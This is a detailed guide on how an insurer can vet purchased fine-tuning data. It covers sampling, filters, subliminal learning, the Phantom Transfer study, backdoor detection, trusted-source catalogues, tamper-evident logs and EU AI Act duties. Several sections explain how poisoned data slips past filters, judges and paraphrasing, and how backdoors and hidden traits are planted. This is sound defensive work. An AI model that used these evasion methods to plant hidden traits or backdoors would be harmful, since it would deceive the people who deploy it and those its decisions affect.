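The insurer can test how many faults its reviewers catch. A colleague hides 50 faulty examples in a copy of the sample and counts how many the reviewers report. Some have wrong decisions, some repeat an odd phrase and some favour one repair firm. If the reviewers report 30, they catch about 60 per cent of faults of these kinds, but they may do much worse with kinds the colleague didn't think of. The test copy must never leave quarantine.

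Choosing replies by A's labeller codes works better than picking them at random. Suppose one of the 400 freelancers behind batch 1 wrote 90 poisoned replies out of 95. If reviewers read two replies from every freelancer, 800 in all, they have a 99.8 per cent chance of reading at least one poisoned reply. With 800 replies picked at random from the batch, the chance is 85 per cent. Most of this advantage disappears if reviewers recognise only one poisoned reply in ten, since both methods then find the attack less than a fifth of the time. But the codes still let a reviewer who finds one suspicious reply go straight to the same freelancer's other 94.

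### What a filter needs to know

A filter is a program that scores every example and flags the suspicious ones, so it can cover a whole delivery. Han and colleagues group filters by what the defender must already know. Most of these filters compare examples by their features, which are numbers a model computes so that similar examples get similar numbers.

Some filters use the labels to find suspect examples. Deep k-NN, a method for images, finds an example's nearest neighbours and flags the example if its label differs from the most common label among them. An insurer could similarly compare the decision on each claim with the decisions on the most similar claims. This needs no reference data, but it relies on the labels being mostly right, and a dishonest labeller can change the labels.

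Other filters look for outliers and also need no reference data. One of these, activation clustering, splits the examples of each class into two groups by the internal activations they produce in a model, and flags the smaller group. Han and colleagues say such methods tend to throw away a lot of clean data to catch the poison.

A third group of filters compares the delivery with examples verified as clean. Some need 100 verified examples and others 1,000, while one uses 10,000 for a dataset of 50,000 images. These examples have to be almost perfectly clean. In the study of annotators that Han and colleagues cite, filters of this type failed when less than 1 per cent of their verified examples were poisoned, and one did worse than a random baseline when a single image in its set of 100 was poisoned. The insurer's archive of old claims is a useful source of clean examples because the insurer's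 own staff wrote the replies.

SAGE, the filter that Han and colleagues built, needs only 22 verified examples in its usual setting, but two of them must be confirmed poison. The researchers first train a model on a separate collection of images, so that it learns to place similar images close together. SAGE then compares each new image with the 22 verified ones. Each verified image gets a weight that rises steeply with its similarity to the new image, and the score is

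poison score = total weight of the verified poisoned images ÷ total weight of all verified images

SAGE removes any image that scores 0.5 or more.

The researchers tested the SAGE filter on a standard set of 50,000 images that included 500 poisoned ones. Against three attacks that work without a trigger, it found at least 480 of the 500 on average and removed between 769 and 995 images in total. These attacks succeeded in 15 to 100 per cent of trials without a defence and in at most 5 per cent after filtering. Another filter, EPIC, reached the same 5 per cent in one of these tests but discarded about 20,000 images, so a low attack success rate alone doesn't show that a filter works well. SAGE did less well against four backdoor attacks, whose success rates fell from around 90 per cent to between 13 and 46 per cent. On a second dataset with 200 image classes, it found only about half of the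 poisoned images.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE only on images, and they say other kinds of data would need a separate evaluation. SAGE also needs two confirmed poisoned examples, and the insurer has none. A filter like this could be useful after a reviewer has found the first few poisoned claims and wants to find the rest. Even then, an attacker could weaken it by making the poisoned examples less alike, which the researchers acknowledge but didn't test.

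When the verified clean images were chosen at random, rather than two from each class, SAGE wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. This finding should apply more widely. If the insurer's reference set contained no subsidence claims, a filter might well flag honest ones because they resemble nothing in the set.

### A filter's results on A's delivery

Suppose the insurer finds a filter that catches 90 per cent of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones, which would be good by the standards of the published tests. If A's delivery contains 250 poisoned examples and 59,750 clean ones, the filter catches 225 poisoned examples, misses 25 and wrongly flags about 2,988 clean ones. A reviewer would need 160 hours to read all the flagged examples, only 7 per cent of which are poisoned.

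The remaining 25 poisoned examples are fewer than the 50 to 90 that worked in the fine-tuning experiments, so the filter may have stopped the attack. But the insurer wouldn't know there had been an attack. With no poison, the filter would have flagged 3,000 examples instead of 3,213, and nobody could tell those results apart.

An attacker who expects the filter can plant more poisoned examples. If A's delivery contains 3,000, 300 get through, which is more than the 250 that were enough even in pretraining. But 3,000 is 5 per cent of the delivery, so a reviewer who recognises every poisoned example needs to read a sample of only 59 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. A reviewer who recognises only one in ten needs to read 598. The two checks work better together because the filter forces the attacker to plant more examples, which makes sampling more likely to find one.

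This arithmetic assumes that each poisoned example has a separate 90 per cent chance of being caught. Poisoned examples often come from one attacker using one method, so a filter is likely to catch nearly all of them or almost none. A filter's average of 90 per cent across several known attacks is a poor guide to how it will perform against the next one. The guardrail models in *Malice in Agentland* missed nearly all the directly poisoned examples. The NSA guidance calls the filtering of training data for large models "a best-effort endeavor" and doesn't prescribe a method.

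Deleting everything the filter flags would save the reading time but lose 5 per cent of the clean examples. Even this small loss matters, because a filter tends to flag unusual examples and the assistant most needs training on unusual claims.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Every check so far assumes that a poisoned example contains something a person or program could find. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025, casts doubt on this. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the teacher's answers. When asked about animals, the student favours cats, although its training data contained only numbers. *Subliminal Steering* (2026)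 reports that other researchers have transferred harmful tendencies as well as harmless preferences in this way.

The effect is most reliable when teacher and student derive from the same model. In the original experiments, it almost disappeared when a model from a different developer trained on the teacher's data. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same effect in models that handle images, where it grew stronger as the student trained on more of the teacher's output. The paper also cites work that suppressed the effect by removing a small set of "divergence tokens", which occur where teachers with different traits would have chosen different words. A buyer would have trouble finding these tokens without access to the teachers.

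Researchers disagree about whether the training method matters. Some have reported that the effect requires a particular family of training algorithms, or that it occurs only when the developer trains a small add-on instead of adjusting all of a model's parameters. *Subliminal Steering* used a stronger way of giving the teacher its trait and found that the trait transferred without either condition. The insurer therefore shouldn't count on its choice of training method for protection.

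A language model wrote the 13,000 variants in A's batch 3. If that model is from the same family as the insurer's base model, the insurer has a good reason not to use the batch.

### *Phantom Transfer*

However, a different base model may not be enough. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning to work between unrelated models and in an ordinary fine-tuning dataset. They told a teacher model to feel warmly about a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer 52,000 general requests briefly. Two filters then removed every answer that mentioned the target or showed any detectable warmth towards it. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise. In one example, the question is what an API is and the answer is "A software intermediary."

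They fine-tuned other models on this data and asked each one 50 versions of a question about its favourite country, leader or religion. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target, while most of those trained on the poisoned data named it often. It made little difference which model had written the answers in the training data.

The researchers then tried six main defences. One removed a tenth of the data at random, as a baseline. Two looked for unusual word frequencies, and two used a language model as a judge. One filter of each kind used no information about the attack. The second word filter had a clean version of the same dataset for comparison, and the second judge had a full description of the attack's method and target. The last defence had another model paraphrase every answer. None of the four filters flagged more than 6 per cent of the poisoned examples, and they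 flagged clean examples at similar rates.

The researchers also tested five other defences, including standard outlier filters and a classifier trained on actual poison samples, which no real buyer would have. The table shows how often one student model, GPT-4.1 Mini, named the target after some of these defences were applied.

| Target | A tenth removed at random | Informed judge | Paraphrasing | Classifier trained on the poison |
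|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from the judge and from paraphrasing marginal. That description fits the judge, but paraphrasing cut the effect by more than half for three of the four targets. It did less for the larger GPT-4.1, where the figure for Reagan fell only from 80 to 60 per cent. Paraphrasing weakens the attack without reliably stopping it, and it would also expose the insurer to any traits of the rewriting model.

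The same filters did well against cruder attacks. Both kinds caught every example in a dataset with a conspicuous trigger word, and the informed judge did the same in several subtler datasets. Filters are still worth running because an attacker may be less careful than these researchers.

Most of the experiments in *Phantom Transfer* used datasets in which every example was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean data, success depended on the poisoned share rather than the number of poisoned examples. 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors, so the type of attack affects which supplier is the greater danger. An attacker at E, which supplies 2 per cent of the insurer's training data, would probably achieve little with this method, while one at A could control 60 per cent. Adding clean data should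 help against this attack, though it does little against an ordinary backdoor.

The type of request also affects how well the poisoning works. The student named the target more than half the time when the poisoned answers were to open-ended requests, such as asking for a story, but less than 20 per cent of the time when the requests were less open. A teacher has little room to hide signals in a decision to pay or ask for photographs, but more in a long letter to a customer.

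The researchers also chose famous targets. They suspect the method works because models learn common associations with these names during pretraining. If so, it might fail for a local repair firm that was not in the base model's pretraining data. The researchers measured stated preferences, so nobody has shown that this kind of training data can change a decision about money.

The method also worked for a backdoor that made the model favour Catholicism when Reagan was mentioned. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing stopped it. Half of the dataset's 50,000 examples were poisoned.

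The attacker's instruction to the teacher never appears in the delivered data. It may appear in the instructions and edit history that the insurer requests from suppliers, but a dishonest supplier can falsify these. For batch 3, it is simpler for the insurer to discard A's variants and generate its own from batch 1, using a model and instructions it controls.

### Training a trial model

The last check is to test how the data affects a model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests training models on different datasets or subsets and comparing their outputs, since a model trained on compromised data may behave differently from the rest. It acknowledges that this may be impractical for lower-risk systems.

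The insurer could train six trial models in quarantine, one on all five suppliers' deliveries and each of the others on all but one. All six answer the same 500 claims, which the insurer's own handlers have written so that no supplier could have planted anything in them. If every model recommends a certain repair firm except the one trained without C's data, C's examples about that firm need a closer look. Some differences will be innocent. For example, a model trained without E's data will refer fewer claims for investigation, because no other supplier's data teaches it to do so.

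This comparison finds a backdoor only if a test claim contains the trigger. A program can insert each phrase from the engineer's list into a few ordinary claims and record whether the decision changes. Testing 300 phrases in 10 claims on six models produces 18,000 replies, but a person needs to look only at those where the phrase changed the decision. The method won't find a trigger that isn't on the list, and nobody has measured how often it would work.

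The insurer can also ask the trial model about its preferences. When Draganov and colleagues questioned models trained on their pro-Reagan data, a judging model flagged a problem every time, but it also flagged a clean model 30 per cent of the time. The same questions were much less effective at detecting models with a backdoor.

Trial models should be close in size to the final one. A very small model takes little compute to train but may learn the planted behaviour less reliably, as in *Malice in Agentland*. Draganov and colleagues also found that their method affected larger models more.

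### Searching a trained model for a backdoor

Ideally, the insurer could run a detector on the trial model to learn whether it contains a backdoor. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, spent several years on this problem in its TrojAI programme. Research teams submitted detectors, and the programme's testers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. Reese and colleagues report that two approaches emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but works best on small models and when the tester has other models for reference. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It was arguably the more successful approach, but it takes far more computing, and a language model has an enormous number of possible inputs to search.

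In the programme's test on large language models, the four best detectors separated clean from backdoored models perfectly, but every backdoor in that test worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did about as well as guessing. Twelve models are too few for firm conclusions, and weaker backdoors had made only a small difference in an earlier round with question-answering models. The result is still worrying for an insurer because, as Reese and colleagues point out, an attacker who can use a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time. For example, a fraudster whose backdoor works on four claims in ten could submit ten claims and expect about four to succeed.

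Detectors also raised false alarms on clean models that had learned misleading shortcuts from honest data. The insurer's model might learn to approve any claim containing the word "burst", because nearly all the burst-pipe claims in its training data were genuine. A detector can't easily tell such a shortcut from an attack, but the insurer would want to know about either, since a fraudster could exploit both.

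The programme hardly covered models with more than seven billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues describe the security of today's large language models as an unsolved problem. They also found no way to be certain that a backdoor is completely gone. If a detector flags a trial model, the insurer should discard the model and look for the cause in the data.

### Accepting or rejecting

The insurer should set its grounds for rejection before the test begins, because a manager with a deadline will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

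| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| A signature, hash or count doesn't match the manifest | Reject without opening the files, and ask the supplier for an explanation |
| A file contains code that runs on loading | Reject, and alert the security team |
| A phrase, repair firm or labeller shows an unexplained pattern | Hold the delivery and read every example that shares it |
| Reviewers find scattered mistakes in no common direction | Return for correction, then repeat the whole test |
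| Reviewers confirm a planted example | Reject the whole delivery |
| None of these | Accept this version for a stated use |

The insurer should reject a whole delivery over one planted example, if its contract allows, because deleting only the examples that reviewers found would leave those that nobody read. If reviewers find 3 planted examples in a random sample of 718 from A, the best estimate for the whole delivery is about 250. The NSA guidance says buyers should not store suspicious data. The insurer should follow this advice for the training system but keep a sealed copy in quarantine, because investigators will need it.

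If A's delivery passes, the insurer should record what staff did and how likely they were to find an attack, rather than just marking the data as clean. Suppose reviewers read 718 random examples, found nothing, and had caught 60 per cent of the hidden test examples. They would have had an 83 per cent chance of finding an attack that used 250 examples like the hidden ones, but only a 48 per cent chance if it used 90. Together with A's labeller codes, this reasonably supports training on batch 1 while a claims handler still reviews every reply before payment. It is too little evidence for an assistant that pays claims on its own. Batch 2 stays on hold even if it passes every check, because the insurer still doesn't know who wrote it.

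## Building and enforcing a trusted-source catalogue

Batch 2 is on hold, but the file is still on the insurer's servers, and an engineer who missed the decision could train a model on it. The dataset inventory won't stop her, because it lists bad datasets as well as good ones. The trusted-source catalogue lists only the datasets the insurer allows for training, with the version, purpose and end date for each. Batch 2 is in the inventory but not in the catalogue, so if the training system loads only what the catalogue permits, the engineer's job will fail even if she doesn't know about the hold.

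### Where the idea comes from

In December 2021, Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* introduced a framework for assessing the security of AI systems. The framework, Microsoft's *AI risk assessment*, recommends that organisations collect data from trusted sources, keep an up-to-date list of those sources, and have managers decide case by case whether to use any others. For storage, it recommends that staff should track each dataset and its hash in one central place, check the hash before use, and get a manager's approval for every change.

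HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies companies' information security, has separate requirements for a data inventory and a trusted-source catalogue. The inventory must include each dataset's provenance and sensitivity. The catalogue must cover trusted sources of data for training, testing and fine-tuning, and of documents that a system looks up while answering. Companies must review both at least every six months. The catalogue requirement doesn't mention versions or hashes, so a list of supplier names might well satisfy it.

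FINOS's *Data Provenance and Source Vetting*, a control from a foundation for open-source software in finance, adds that an organisation must authorise data for its intended purpose. NIST (2026) is considering controls that would restrict inputs to trusted sources and respond automatically when data fails an integrity check. So far it has only listed these controls by name, in a January discussion draft about predictive AI, such as systems that forecast machine failures. NIST has since renamed the project, and on 20 October 2026 the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, had nothing newer than that draft.

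This advice comes from ordinary security practice rather than from trials of catalogues, and there is generally little evidence about AI safeguards. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed attacks on AI agents and the safeguards researchers had proposed. Of 660 safeguard-attack pairs, researchers had directly tested 278, and strong protection was uncommon. The case for a catalogue therefore rests mostly on how it works and what an insider could still do.

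### Approving a version for a use

If the catalogue listed supplier A as approved, it would let in batch 2, next year's delivery before anyone had tested it, and any file that an intruder at A sent under A's name. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* advises engineers to assume that an attacker has compromised the data provider as well as the data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's registry of approved models follows a stricter rule, under which each new version must be tested first, and the same rule suits datasets. If the entry includes file hashes, the approval covers only those exact files, and changing even one comma requires a new approval.

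Approval should also cover only a stated use. The tests on A's delivery were good enough for an assistant whose replies a claims handler checks, but too weak for one that pays claims on its own. As with restricted open data, the limit has to cover the whole model and any later model built from it. A model trained on five datasets may do only what all five catalogue entries allow, so if four permit unattended payment and A's doesn't, the model must not pay claims unattended.

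Every delivery needs its own approval, and engineers may object to the amount of paperwork, but much of the work carries over from earlier deliveries. If nothing has changed, the insurer doesn't have to investigate A's ownership again, so the reviewer can concentrate on the new files. Data that grows every day, such as the handlers' corrections to the assistant's drafts, is harder to approve this way. The insurer could save the corrections in a fixed file once a month and submit that file for approval.

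### Supplier A's entry

The insurer wants only batch 1 of A's delivery, but A signed the full file of 60,000 examples. When an engineer extracts batch 1 and reformats its dates, she creates a new file with a new hash, which A never signed. A training program that checked only for A's signature would reject this file and accept the original delivery, including batches 2 and 3. Microsoft treats a subset of a dataset as a dataset in its own right, and the insurer should do the same. The catalogue entry links the new file to A's original through the engineer's script.

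| Field | Entry (invented details) |
|---|---|
| Source | Supplier A, household claims |
| Exact version | Batch 1 of version 2: 38,000 examples, with dates in the insurer's format |
| Hashes | SHA-256 codes of A's original, the script and the finished file |
| Signers | A for the original; the insurer's data engineer for the finished file |
| Evidence reviewed | A's vetting answers, the provenance record and the acceptance test, in which reviewers read 718 examples from the whole delivery and found nothing planted |
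| Known weakness | The test had only a 48 per cent chance of finding 90 poisoned examples |
| Permitted use | Fine-tuning an assistant whose every reply a handler checks before payment |
| Risk rating | 8 out of 12, including the highest score for access |
| Owner | Claims data manager |
| Requester, reviewer, approver | Machine-learning engineer; security analyst; head of household claims |
| Approval and expiry | 26 October 2026; 26 April 2027 |
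| Conditions | Suspend if A has a security incident or a new owner; variants written from this file need their own entry |

The rating is 8, which is A's earlier total of 9 minus the one point that the insurer removes by using only batch 1. A limit of 50 replies per freelancer could lower the access score for future deliveries, but many of the freelancers who wrote batch 1 had already written more than 50.

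The known-weakness line is easy to leave out, but the approver probably needs it more than any other. Without it, the approver sees the same "acceptance test passed" for A, where reviewers read about one example in 84, and for E, where they read every example.

The approver signs the whole entry, including the hashes, so nobody can later attach the approval to a different file. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, the coalition that develops content credentials, suggests storing the hash of a single-file dataset in a content credential. This is a convenient way to send a signed hash with the data, but it doesn't replace the approval.

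### From request to removal

An engineer requests one version of a source for one purpose and explains why the model needs it. A reviewer from outside the project reads the evidence and recommends a decision. A manager who is accountable for the assistant's mistakes then decides. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Security* describes a similar process for approving AI models, with a security review, a check of the training data's provenance and a final sign-off from the business owner. A firm with a three-person AI team can borrow a reviewer from internal audit.

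After approval, an operator releases the files by copying them into the store that training jobs read from. A program recomputes the hashes at this point, since somebody could have altered a file after the test.

The entry then needs an expiry date, because the insurer may learn something new about the file even though the file itself won't change. A could report a break-in, or researchers could publish a better test for poisoned text. HITRUST's six-monthly review has the same purpose, but if the reviewer forgets it, the old approval stays in force. Once an expiry date passes, the training system stops loading the file until someone renews the entry. Before entering a new date, the reviewer should ask A what has changed and rerun any test that has improved.

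Anyone at the insurer should be able to suspend an entry, but only the approver should be able to restore it, because a mistaken suspension may delay a training run by a day, while a missed one could put a backdoor into service. Suspension only blocks new training, so models already trained on the source may need a recall. If the insurer removes an entry permanently, it should keep the record and the reason. Otherwise an engineer could request the same file two years later, and a new reviewer could approve it.

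Sometimes a manager will want to use data before the review is complete. Suppose the claims director wants to show the board how the assistant refers suspicious claims, but staff have read only half of E's 2,000 examples. Microsoft recommends that managers approve such exceptions individually and document the reason. Each exception should also have an end date that covers both the data and the model trained on it, because otherwise the model can stay in use for years after permission to use the data expires. The director's exception could allow one training run on one file, on an isolated machine with made-up claims, and require staff to delete the model after 14 days. An extension should need a new request and a more senior approver, because a manager who can renew an exception with one click will probably keep renewing it.

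### When a training job starts

A catalogue works as a control only if the training system checks it every time. The check could run like this:

1. An engineer submits a job that names the data files, the starting model and the new model's intended use.
2. The system copies the files into a read-only folder and computes their hashes there.
3. It finds the entry for each hash and checks the approver's signature, the expiry date, any suspension and the permitted uses. It also checks the starting model's own limits.
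4. It writes the result to a log.
5. If everything passes, training begins from the read-only copy. If anything fails, the job stops and the system alerts the security team.

The system copies the files first because, if it checked a file's hash in the shared folder and opened the file later, someone could swap the file in between. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a chapter of the AI Exchange, mentions two other ways to prevent this. The system can verify data as it reads it, or it can use content-addressable storage, in which a file's hash serves as its address. A changed file then has a different address, so a job that uses the approved address won't load the changed file.

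The signature protects the catalogue itself. A database administrator could add a row for batch 2, but couldn't produce the head of claims' signature on it. The system also has to stop when it can't reach the catalogue. If it carried on without checking, anyone who could disconnect the catalogue could load any file.

An attacker could still add data after a dataset is approved. Training code often trims, mixes or reformats examples just before use, and a few extra lines of code could insert poisoned examples or download them from a website. Engineers should therefore prepare the data first and submit the finished file for approval. The training machines should have no internet access, and a second engineer should review any change to the training code.

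### A log that staff can't quietly rewrite

The purpose of the signed, append-only log in the NSA guidance is to stop any single party from manipulating the data without leaving evidence. In a common design, the system gives each log entry a code that depends on all the entries before it:

code of entry n = hash(text of entry n + code of entry n − 1)

Suppose entry 212 shows that an engineer used an exception to train on E's unread examples, and she later edits the entry to show an approved file instead. The code stored with entry 212 no longer matches its text. If she replaces that code, entry 213 stops matching, and each entry she corrects after that makes the next one stop matching.

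An engineer who controls the log server could recompute the chain from entry 212 onwards. Two measures make this much harder. The training system signs every entry with a key that the server's administrators can't use, and each evening it sends the latest code to the internal audit department, which keeps a copy. A rewritten chain ends in a different code from the one the auditors hold. The auditors can also use their copy to detect whether somebody has cut off the most recent entries, which would leave the rest of the chain looking sound. A person with both the server and the signing key could still rewrite anything since the previous evening, so the insurer might send the code every hour.

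The log should cover requests, approvals, suspensions, exceptions and refused jobs as well as completed training runs. It should hold hashes and staff identities but not the claims themselves. The NSA guidance notes that an organisation may need to delete old data, and an insurer may have to erase a policyholder's claim. The insurer can do so without breaking the chain if the claim was never in the log.

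### How much enforcement to pay for

The cheapest catalogue is a manual list, such as a spreadsheet that engineers consult before they train a model. A gated data store runs the checks described above, and training jobs can read data only from that store. Signed build records add a check before deployment. When training finishes, the system signs a record containing the hashes of the input files, the code and the finished model, and the deployment system rejects any model without a valid record. The costs in the table are rough guesses for a company that already has its own training system.

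| Method | Likely cost | What it stops | What an insider could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual list | A few days, then an hour or two a week | Honest mistakes by people who look at the list | Ignore the list, or add a row to it |
| Gated data store | One or two months of engineering | Jobs on the insurer's training system that use unapproved files | Train a model elsewhere and bring it in; change the gate's rules, as its administrator |
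| Gated store with signed build records | Several more months, and staff to look after the keys | Deployment of a model trained outside the gate | Misuse the signing key, or change the deployment system's rules |

Even the most expensive method won't help if the reviewer and approver conspire, or if a poisoned file passes its tests and two honest people approve it. OWASP acknowledges that supply-chain controls depend on accurate records and that false provenance claims weaken those controls.

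A manual list is a reasonable start for a team that is still experimenting, and it costs so little that there is little reason to wait. The insurer should have a gated store before its assistant goes into service. Build records become worth the money when the assistant starts to pay claims without a handler, because a model that one engineer trained on a laptop could then cause large losses. Until it has build records, the insurer can follow a slower rule that Microsoft recommends, which is to take any model trained on untracked data out of production until staff can match it to a known dataset.

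### How catalogues fail

Stale approvals are probably the most common failure, because nothing seems wrong while they remain in place. A reviewer with 40 entries to renew by Friday may extend them all without checking the evidence. An auditor can spot the problem by looking for batches of renewals with the same date and wording, and for approvals that predate a supplier's merger or breach.

A catalogue entry that identifies a dataset by its web address can lead to someone else's files if the account changes hands. If a hosting site lets people reuse old names, for example, a stranger could register the name of a university that has closed its account. Expired domains carry the same risk. Signs of a change include a recent creation date on an account that should be older and the disappearance of the publisher's earlier datasets. A gate that checks hashes will refuse the new files, so the danger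 is greatest for firms that approve addresses or publishers' names.

Honest suppliers also make silent updates. B might correct 300 typing errors and upload the new file under the old version number. The gate stops the next job, the engineer rings B, and B confirms that it made the change. The insurer should then treat the corrected file as a new version. A program can list the 300 changed examples so that a reviewer reads only those. If the insurer lets staff paste the new hash into the old entry instead, an intruder at B can get changes accepted by making them on a day when B is correcting typing errors. An entry with a new hash but no new test result is a sign that someone has done this.

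People usually copy data outside the gate because they are in a hurry. For example, an engineer exports a dataset to her laptop, adds some examples from a website and trains a small model that works well enough for her colleagues to start using it. The store's log may show that a person, rather than a training job, read a whole dataset. Bills for rented computing are also useful evidence. If the insurer paid for 900 hours of training in October and the log accounts for only 600, someone should find out what the other 300 were used for.

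The last failure is one person acting as both requester and approver. This can happen without intent to cheat, for example when the head of claims is on holiday and lends an engineer her approval rights. The system should compare the people behind the accounts rather than the account names, since an administrator may have two accounts. Even if the requester and approver are different people, an approval three minutes after the request suggests that the approver didn't read the evidence.

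### What an auditor can measure

The auditor's main measure is coverage, which depends on what the auditor counts. Suppose the insurer trains its assistant on the 78,000 examples that remain without A's batches 2 and 3, and only E's 2,000 lack an approval. Coverage is then 97 per cent by examples and four out of five by datasets. The most useful count is of models in service whose training files all had a valid approval on the day of training, and the assistant does not qualify. The 97 per cent is misleading because E's 2,000 unapproved examples could include 90 poisoned ones more than 20 times over.

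The auditor should also test the gate. For AI models, Microsoft recommends trying to deploy both approved and unapproved models to confirm that the system blocks only the unapproved ones. For data, the auditor can write 50 ordinary claims with correct replies and submit them as an unapproved file. The file has to be harmless because the gate may fail and let it through. The training job should be a small trial run whose model nobody will deploy, and the engineers shouldn't know the date in advance.

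| File the auditor submits | Correct result |
|---|---|
| A's batch 1, for an assistant with a handler's check | The job starts |
| The 50 harmless claims, without approval | Refusal |
| A's batch 1 with one comma changed | Refusal |
| A file whose approval expired yesterday | Refusal |
| A's batch 1, for an assistant that pays claims unattended | Refusal |

The test includes an approved file because a gate that refused everything would otherwise pass. After each refusal, the auditor checks that the log records the correct reason and that the security team received an alert and acted on it. If nobody reads the alert, an insider whose file was blocked can keep trying.

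The auditor can also run three quick checks: suspend an entry and time how long the system takes to refuse it, count exceptions past their end date, and recompute the log's codes to compare the last one with the copy in internal audit. It also helps to count how many training runs needed an exception. If a third did, the approval process may be too slow for the engineers, and some of them are probably working around it.

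Auditors who follow a published framework may need to add these tests themselves. For its catalogue requirement, HITRUST gives the example of evidence that the organisation maintains a catalogue, which a well-kept spreadsheet could provide. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is intended to make every requirement testable and has a chapter on the integrity and traceability of training data. It recommends at least the second of its three levels of requirements for most systems in production. That level covers systems that handle personal data or make consequential decisions, so it would apply to the insurer's assistant even while a handler checks every reply.

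## What laws, standards and public buyers require

The insurer's auditor will also want to know which of these controls are compulsory. A regulator can fine a company for breaking a law, but a public buyer's conditions bind only the companies that sign its contracts. Certification against a standard is usually voluntary, and government guides are advice, but a customer can make a standard or guide compulsory for its supplier by writing it into their contract.

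### When the EU AI Act applies

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is broadly the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. High-risk systems are either safety-related AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, or AI for listed sensitive uses, such as assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Handling household claims is not a listed use, so the insurer's assistant would probably fall outside these duties. If the insurer used the same model to price health cover, it would become the provider of a high-risk system.

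Even then, the duties would not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed their start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It cites the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

A system already in service on the relevant date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, but a provider whose system is meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether fine-tuning on a new delivery of data counts as a significant design change. An insurer that launches a pricing model in November 2027 and retrains it in January 2028 should therefore get legal advice before assuming the exemption still applies.

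### Data records and protection against poisoning

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their training, validation and test data. This covers how they collected the data, where it came from, and any labelling, cleaning or merging. The data must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors", and providers must identify gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

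The article does not mention poisoning or specify how detailed a record of origin must be. "Bought from supplier A" is a record of origin, but an investigator who finds a bad reply needs the labeller's code. Batch 2 would be hard to defend even on a loose reading of the article, because its authors are unknown.

Providers are expected to prove compliance through technical documentation. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the documentation must describe each dataset, including its origin, how it was labelled and cleaned, and how its versions can be traced. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. For insurance pricing, the provider assesses its own compliance, so a regulator may not read the documentation until something has gone wrong. An insurer that keeps the inventory and catalogue up to date would already have most of the records it needs.

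Article 15(5) mentions poisoning. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data and pretrained components. A provider that fine-tunes a model on outside data would struggle to argue that such measures are never appropriate. However, the article doesn't specify a test, sample size or acceptable failure rate. A regulator might be satisfied with a reading of 718 of A's examples, or might also expect a trial model.

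Finck (2025) identifies shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity rules in Article 15 of the EU AI Act, and draws on recent machine-learning research to examine how hard the rules may be to implement. The analysis is meant to help people write the standards, official guidelines and benchmarks that may eventually settle how much robustness and security is enough. The European Commission must issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15.

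Some providers may be able to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. The Omnibus confirms that a high-risk system covered by that Act is deemed to comply with the cybersecurity part if it meets certain conditions. One condition is an EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer states that the product meets the security requirements. A provider that relies on this route should check that its risk assessment covers training data as well as passwords and software updates.

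### Whether a data supplier has to sign an agreement

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies "an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components, or processes" for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, doesn't mention datasets. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list in July 2026 but did not add datasets.

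A firm that labels claims to order is probably supplying a service, so the article should cover it. It's less certain that the article covers a finished dataset, though a lawyer could reasonably call one a component. The Act's introductory text supports this reading. *Recital 88 Written agreement on the provision of information*, on ai-act-law.eu, refers to components and processes that a provider incorporates for purposes including model training and retraining. A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a duty by itself. Articles 10 and 15 leave the provider responsible for the data either way, so the insurer would be unwise to treat this uncertainty as a reason to buy data without an agreement.

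The provider may also have no contract with the company that made the data. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a model through a cloud service and has a contract with the cloud company, but possibly none with the firm that supplied the dataset. If the insurer bought D's claims through a cloud company's marketplace, it would need either the cloud company to obtain D's labelling records or its own agreement with D.

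Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, in a project that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. He worries about asking too much of suppliers as well as too little. Because the Act doesn't specify which information they must share, some may stop selling to providers of high-risk systems, or fear having to disclose trade secrets. He also warns that duties meant for high-risk systems could become requirements for everyone who supplies AI inputs.

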